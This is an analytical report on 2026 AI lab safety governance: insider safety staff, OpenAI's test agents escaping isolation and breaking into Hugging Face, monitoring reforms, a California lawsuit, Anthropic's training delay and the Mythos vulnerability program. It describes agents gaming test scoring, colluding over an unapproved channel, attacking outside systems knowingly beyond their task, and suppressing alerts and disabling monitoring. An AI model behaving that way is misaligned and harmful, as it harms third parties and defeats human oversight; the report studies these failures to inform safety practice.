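This power is in one way easier to use than the board's was in 2023. The committee can block a model without dismissing anybody, so it need not force the staff to choose between the directors and a popular chief executive. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board when the new structure began, which makes a real conflict between the two boards unlikely. The committee also has to learn of a danger before it can act. Its clearest power is over releases, and a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it.

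### Ten worried people in a careless company

Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they work against their developers. In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), he asked what a very small group could do in a company that does not share its concern about safety.

Shlegeris begins with the most cautious standard that people in the field discuss. A developer that met it would keep the chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use below 1%, or below 5% if the AI tried quite hard to get around the safeguards. He thinks competition will probably keep companies from holding themselves to this standard, and that even fairly reasonable developers will be in a great hurry. The developer in his scenario is also rushed, and it makes little effort. It talks about AI risk in general terms, while ten of its employees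 seriously worry that its systems might be misaligned.

These ten cannot stop a project, and they can keep working only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Anything they propose therefore has to require few resources; Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. It also has to barely affect anyone else's work, because colleagues will reverse a measure that slows them down. Within their own team, they can use methods as complicated as they like.

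Within those limits, they could add safeguards, gather concrete evidence of danger to win over their colleagues, and do research towards an AI that people could trust with harder decisions. Shlegeris thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were really thoughtful. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, although he says it depends on their skills.

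Shlegeris argues for outside research because the ten can do so little themselves. Many more people who share their concern will work outside the company than in it, and they can spend years making a method cheap and simple. The insiders then need only enough influence to get it adopted. If the careless company is well ahead, he suggests that more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize research it could adopt over reducing the risks from their own systems. If several companies are level, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave generally useful research to others.

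This is a sensible response to the gap between discovery and adoption, since even one determined employee might get a method adopted, but only if it puts very little burden on the company.

Several people who replied to the essay thought that Shlegeris overrated such employees. A commenter identified as Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, argued that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone's work harder, because in a large, fast-moving company even finding out what another team is doing means bothering someone. Rohin later allowed one exception, which was that the ten might be able to check records of how the company used its own AI systems, especially if the company also learned something it wanted to know.

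The commenters also disagreed about how much computing power ten people among a thousand researchers would get. Equal shares would give them 1%. A defender of the scenario thought they could get more, because much of what they wanted would also be useful for other reasons. Rohin expected about 0.3%, since the company would value their work less than other people's, but thought that was enough for useful research. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised the superalignment effort, which is consistent with the average of 2% calculated above.

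Rohin also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve anything, though a well-chosen group might. The defender agreed that some of the ten would need a political skill that is unusual in the field.

A company could also shut them out. It might stop hiring people with such concerns or forbid them to publish evidence that its systems were dangerous. If AI did most of the work, a small trusted group could run the most important project without telling the other employees. The ten could still appeal to outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs did so in July 2026, when they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI.

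OpenAI's record gives the sceptics some support. Its superalignment team had more than ten people, well-known leaders and a public promise from the company, yet it struggled to get what it asked for. But the team asked for far more than Shlegeris's ten would, so its failure does not show that a smaller request would fail too.

The record also makes it doubtful that such a group would last. Kokotajlo warned that the majority and the company's incentives shape which views seem reasonable to the people who stay. Of ten worried employees, five might resign, and the other five might worry less each year.

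### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI failed to control its own systems during testing. Anyone who thinks a competent few are enough to make AI safe has to assume that the leading labs can do at least that.

OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran them as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but it did not apply all the safeguards that protect its public products. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and into some of OpenAI's own systems.

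OpenAI invited two outside groups, Redwood and the evaluation organisation METR, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to get passing scores, often on impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

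The harm was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's handling of the warnings is more troubling than the damage. The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

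| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the unapproved channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information does not reach the leaders who handle the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to agents using the channel | The staff on call decide that the test can continue |
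| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an internal service to fail | The security team repairs and rebuilds the service, and testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion has affected its data |
| 19–21 July | Another security alert leads to an investigation | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and says so publicly |

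Seven to eight weeks passed between the first observation and the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened. KQED reported that Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Mengesha's argument that somebody outside the labs has to be ready to respond fits this case well.

OpenAI knew how to prevent the break-in. It already had software that scanned its models' recorded reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because engineers improved the software after studying the incident. Rohin thought that checking the company's own use of AI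 was the one measure ten insiders might get approved. Somebody at OpenAI had got it approved, but it failed to help because it did not cover the most dangerous tests.

The three warnings before the attack gave less protection than three separate chances to notice the danger would have, because the people who received the later warnings did not know about the earliest. OpenAI admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour, since it had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by cheating.

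The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that things will probably go extraordinarily well if people show "even moderate prudence". Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), written while the details were still emerging, that the world was not on course for even that, and he saw "staggering incompetence across the board". That judgment is too sweeping for what happened inside OpenAI, where a team noticed the problem in May and a security tool worked in June. But a lab can employ many competent people and still behave incompetently if what they notice does not reach someone with the authority to stop a test.

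### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security and alignment. On 26 August, more than a month after the discovery, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, Astra.

OpenAI then changed its rules. Software must now monitor the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the staff on call had let the test continue. The company also promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Ten insiders would find it hard to get measures like these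 through, since the measures interrupt other people's work, but OpenAI adopted them within weeks of a public embarrassment.

OpenAI (2026) also said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. But the committee's power to stop releases could not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and examined more than a thousand transcripts, concentrating on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the earlier episodes, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they said it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. This is far more scrutiny than anyone outside the Manhattan Project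 gave its calculations before the Trinity test. But the evidence about the warnings OpenAI missed, and about whether its remedies are adequate, still comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that incidents similar to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at his own company. He thought every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Meta also disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

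Amodei leads Anthropic, a competitor that presents itself as the more careful company, so his admission about it carries more weight than criticism of OpenAI alone would. The admission suggests that a lab founded by people worried about safety can make the same kind of mistake, perhaps because all the labs test similar systems in similar ways and under similar pressure.

### California sues

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation it controls, a year after he allowed the restructuring. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

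According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, even well-meaning directors or employees would have had trouble judging the company from what it published. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a serious weakness because the new rules rely heavily on monitoring.

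OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It also cited its published technical reports and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The first point is consistent with what Amodei wrote, but it does little to defend the industry.

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. He also wants a judge to make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its practices would give a court some of the power over OpenAI's conduct that the directors formally had in 2023, and staff could not overturn it by threatening to move to Microsoft.

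## Anthropic's delay of November 2026: what one lab can do alone

The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 hoped to change their rivals' behaviour by example. Anthropic would build AI as capable as anyone's while taking more precautions, and its success would give other companies reasons to take the same precautions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, although no law required it to.

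### How a practice might spread

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects some practices to spread because other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. He adds that its detailed accounts of risk can help the public judge the whole industry. He also asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

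This would help narrow the gap between discovery and adoption, because rivals have a selfish reason to use a good safety method if they lose researchers by ignoring it. The pressure applies only to practices that candidates can see from outside, and a company could respond with a practice that only looks similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

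Amodei admits that although a leading company can pull others up with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals see from a stronger model what is possible, find it easier to raise money to catch up, and lose customers they will try to win back. He also says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz therefore doubts that leading is worth the acceleration. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race too, and he considers even its standards woefully inadequate.

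One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used rough numbers to defend staying in the race. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, its presence raises the overall chance from 60% to about 67%. But if its presence also speeds everybody up enough to lower both chances by seven points, the gain disappears. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and a small change in them would reverse the conclusion.

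Amodei says the "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Some critics think Anthropic is doing that anyway. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it intends to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

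### What rivals copied

No other lab copied Anthropic's first act of restraint. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which set off the commercial race, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Hardly anyone outside the company knew in 2022 that it was holding a model back, so the decision could not have served as an example to other labs.

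The scaling policy that Anthropic published in September 2023 had more influence. It required certain security measures and safeguards once tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to give real help to somebody making a biological weapon. If these measures were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release until they were. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

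OpenAI published a policy with a similar structure that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In the same month, sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such policies. The British government had influenced these companies too, as Anthropic had, by asking leading companies to set out their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023.

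One rival also copied some of the safeguards, though another did not. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a dangerous level of capability with biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter filters. Two months later OpenAI took comparable precautions with its ChatGPT agent, for much the same reason. That same month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for this.

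CA23 is otherwise very critical of Anthropic but grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Filters and published policies slow a company relatively little, though, while a promise to stop can set it back a great deal. OpenAI left itself a way out of its own promise in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

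### From a promise to pause to a decision to delay

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by itself whenever its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It still requires Anthropic to delay development as needed, but only when the company is well ahead, and only until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained or has used up its lead.

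Under the old promise, the length of a pause depended on how long the safeguards took, but now it also depends on how far behind the nearest rival is. If CA23 is right about the lead, the policy would require a delay of less than a month, no matter how serious the danger was.

The revision also introduced public goals with target dates. In one example from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed in February to find ways around its own filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as hundreds of outside testers had together. It had moderate confidence of doing so by January 2027, and it recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Anthropic chooses these goals, can modify them and decides when it has met them. They are easier to keep than a promise to stop, and they require much less of the company.

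By mid-2026 Anthropic was warning that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. It reported that in May Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers added to the company's internal repositories, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Anthropic still maintained that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a pause that others joined.

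In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about later dangers from models that weak. He compared it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He wrote that by 2026 the models were a "gold mine", and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He had also become more worried, because progress had sped up drastically since the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

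Of the three steps he proposed, Anthropic committed to only one without waiting for anyone else, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two needed coordination between companies and between governments. Evaluators can check whether a company has slowed down when it says it has, but they do not slow it down themselves.

### The November measures

Two months later Anthropic did slow down by itself, in four ways:

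| What changed | Terms |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Staff | More than 100 additional engineers to move to safety work |
| Use of new models in research | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable |
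| General release | Paused for new frontier models |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to align its next model better, and protect its parameters better against theft, than it could at the time. No actual or suspected security incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own code to make its models harder to steal. Deutscher describes the transfer of engineers as a plan, so it was not yet complete.

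The 14-day wait is an experiment, and Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it. He recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause in releases is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. None of the four measures stops research, and Amodei still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to halt AI development altogether.

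He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's nearest American rival were three months behind, six weeks would be half of its lead. Six weeks would be about an eighth to a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese models.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that if so, someone inside the company would probably expose it. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, so outsiders may at least be able to examine whether the delay was real.

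*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had started trading eleven days before the announcement, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The following week they briefly fell below their initial price of $83. On the morning of the announcement they were up about 8%, at $98.85. Investors did not rush to sell, though one morning's trading is not enough to tell what they thought of the delay itself.

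### How much time the measures buy

Within days, forecasters estimated how much the measures would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the estimates of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI speeds up AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model themselves. The superintelligence figures in this table are from Gould and Bostock, and the rest are from Lifland.

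| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
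| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

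The training delay has so little effect because it happens once and research continues during those six weeks. Staff can find better training methods, which the postponed run will then use. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the resulting delay, but even twice his figure would be less than a week.

This makes Amodei's comparison with the gaps between labs somewhat misleading. A product released six weeks late may lose six weeks of sales, which matters in a close commercial race. But if Anthropic's research falls behind by only a few days, its technical lead shrinks by far less than six weeks. However, Lifland's figure doesn't count what the company does with the time, and fixing 18,000 security problems is worth something even if superintelligence arrives no later.

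A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. Häggström (2026) gives a simple estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If there are six more generations of Claude before an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Even assuming that no progress happens during a wait, he found the result pitiful.

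Gould and Bostock calculate less than half of that for the same wait, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, the work done in a 14-day wait would have taken 11.7 days with the new model. The lab therefore loses 2.3 days per wait, or 14 days over six generations. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the lab loses seven days per wait, or 42 days over six generations.

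The wait therefore has the most effect when models are improving fastest, as Amodei intends. He compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it, according to The Straits Times.

Most of the remaining differences between the estimates come from the choice of milestone. A later milestone allows more generations of models, and so more waits. A 14-day wait therefore delays the automation of AI research by two weeks and superintelligence by more than five weeks.

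Longer waits seem to add slightly less delay per day. Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days under the 14-day rule and by 2.1 days under the 60-day rule. In September, Amodei hoped for a delay of at least a year, which would take a wait of about 174 days at the second rate. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve a delay that long. The AI Futures Project has suggested that AI research use only models trained at least nine months earlier.

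Amodei recommends the longer wait for every company, but the 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. One lab's wait can delay the first superintelligence by at most that lab's lead, because after that a rival builds it instead. Suppose Anthropic is 30 days ahead of a rival that neither waits nor learns anything from Anthropic's work.

| Length of wait | Delay to Anthropic | Delay to the first superintelligence |
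|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | 30 days |
| 60 days | 126 days | 30 days |

In this example, Anthropic gains the world nothing by waiting 60 days instead of 14, unless its rivals respond, and it falls about three months behind. If Anthropic were not in the lead, neither wait would delay the first superintelligence. Häggström complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, unconditionally. On these numbers, a longer wait by Anthropic alone might not cause any delay. The example does not address his preferred alternative, which is for Anthropic to give up the project.

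Lifland raises the more basic objection that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so no American lab could provide enough time alone, and all of them together probably couldn't either.

### The value of going first

If the measures gain so little time, the best argument for them is that they make it easier for others to act. Amodei presents them as showing that Anthropic believes in the rules it wants governments to make. It is also harder for other companies to dismiss a measure as impossible when one company already practises it.

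A trial can also settle questions that a proposal leaves open. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) addresses some of them, including when the delay should start. Training does not have a single clear end, because a developer saves many versions of a model along the way. Under this proposal, the delay starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of a version with an outside auditor. Until the delay ends, staff may use that version only for safety testing. They may keep training it, though, because a ban on further training would encourage them to save and test fewer versions. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if a harmful model were already causing damage and only the new one could counter it.

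Anthropic's wait is narrower, since it starts after training and rules out only research that would make future models more capable. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research is ruled out. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, thinks it is good to practise the technique now.

Anthropic's choice of 14 days weakens the demonstration, because it is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times interpreted the difference as a sign of how much pressure investors and competitors put on the company. A legislator could reasonably conclude that a two-week wait is practical, but would not learn whether a 60-day wait is. Legislators will learn more if Anthropic lengthens the wait and stays competitive.

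Others think a lab could set a much stronger example by stopping. In the autumn of 2026, people in the field argued over a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The essayist Scott Alexander opposed it because he wanted the more careful companies to keep the option of building a lead and using it for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, saw little practical difference between Alexander's plan and an openly domineering one, since in both the good side has to accelerate to stay ahead of the bad.

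*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes something between a six-week delay and quitting the race. A lab would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other lab paused. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. If the others carried on, it would have lost some ground but would still be in the race.

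Irving also points out that the lab would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Amodei's condition for extending his own delay, dissatisfaction with Anthropic's progress on safety and security, is at least something the company can judge for itself.

The race model described by UChicago News suggests that rivals will slow down only if they believe a careful firm is committed to going slowly. Anthropic's commitment is easier to believe because its measures are public and it has already given something up for them. But the company can end the measures at any time, and nine months earlier it withdrew a more demanding promise.

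OpenAI is the best candidate so far for a rival that followed Anthropic. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher. They also called for limits on how far AI may advance before developers show they have adequate safeguards. But a company is unlikely to reschedule its most important training run in an afternoon, so OpenAI had probably already made the decision. It also had its own reason, because it had been holding back some of its training since the Hugging Face attack.

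Anthropic's essay may still have affected what OpenAI said in public and when. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that warnings from executives and researchers had been growing for months, so it is hard to tell who was following whom. Admitting outside evaluators may have become a little more common, since a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry. There would be clearer evidence of Anthropic's influence if a lab with no recent scandal adopted the 14-day wait, which Anthropic had introduced only days earlier.

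## Claude Mythos and the use of a temporary lead

A lab that is ahead can use its lead to help other people prepare, as well as to delay its next model. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It offered access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had anything similar. It did not sell the model to the public.

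Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

The eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the equipment makers Apple and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may read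 and reuse and volunteers often maintain. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company opened its strongest models to vetted security professionals that October, in three tiers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of one of these models' filters on 50 hacking tasks. The filters blocked all 50 for ordinary customers, 46 in the tier for purely defensive work, and none in the tier for people authorised to test systems by attacking them. A lab that keeps a model on its own servers can therefore loosen its restrictions in stages and tighten them again later.

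### Many flaws found, few fixed

By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In October Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. Both counts together included at least 33,000 serious flaws. Only some of the partners had answered Anthropic's survey, and the company guessed that the true impact was at least five times as large.

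Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, because the partners keep the details private until users have had time to update. The record is clearer for open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models had flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms had checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms had confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
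| Anthropic or the firms had reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers had acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers had released a fix, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of all the reported flaws. By May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious ones, about one in seven, and Anthropic had expected many more fixes soon because most of the reports were recent. New reports kept the fixed share down, but the backlog clearly grew.

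It grew because finding flaws had become much easier than dealing with them. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did far better, since they had paid staff and did not have to persuade a volunteer to act. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker model already on public sale.

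*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic had counted 421 fixes by early September. Maintainers therefore released about 208 fixes in eight weeks, while Claude models flagged almost 12,000 more possible flaws. At that pace, fixing the flaws already reported would take about three years.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, doubts that the backlog is as dangerous as it sounds. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reported that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws in public catalogues that Garrity could trace to Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected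 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. Garrity also found that a second list Anthropic keeps marks only 217 flaws as fixed, and he could not reconcile the two lists.

By either count, most of the flaws remain open. The low number of attacks is harder to interpret. It may mean that the flaws were minor or that users got the fixes in time. The catalogues also leave out flaws that are still secret.

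### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over other frontier labs was a matter of weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, among other things. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* credits both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has observed, and dates both to April 2026.

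Some people doubt that Anthropic had a lead. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws was "just not true", and objected to a company withholding the details and asking for trust. Anthropic agrees that public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but says that Mythos Preview was better at finding the subtlest ones and at exploiting them. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had in an earlier version with an earlier Claude model, which supports Anthropic's account. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

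The lead over open-weight models matters more for defenders. OpenAI could monitor the people using GPT-5.5 and block or ban them, but nobody can do that once a model's parameters are public. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that AISI also assessed.

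In August Z.ai, a Chinese rival, announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, but it also briefly held back the parameters. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing them for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that in Anthropic's tests simple techniques still got around the strengthened safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They judged GLM-5.3 to be about as good as Mythos Preview at building working attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the scores as 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, so it has an interest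 in this conclusion.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured a longer gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Source | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
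| AISI | Leading models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, on short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, on simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, on a combined index | 6–7 |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3, on building attacks | Under 5 |

The last figure counts from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to about 28 August, when Z.ai's two weeks ended. The others compare release dates. Open-weight models seem to catch up sooner on individual skills than on attacks that require many steps in a row. Cautious defenders should plan for the shorter gap, because a skilled attacker can supply some of the missing steps.

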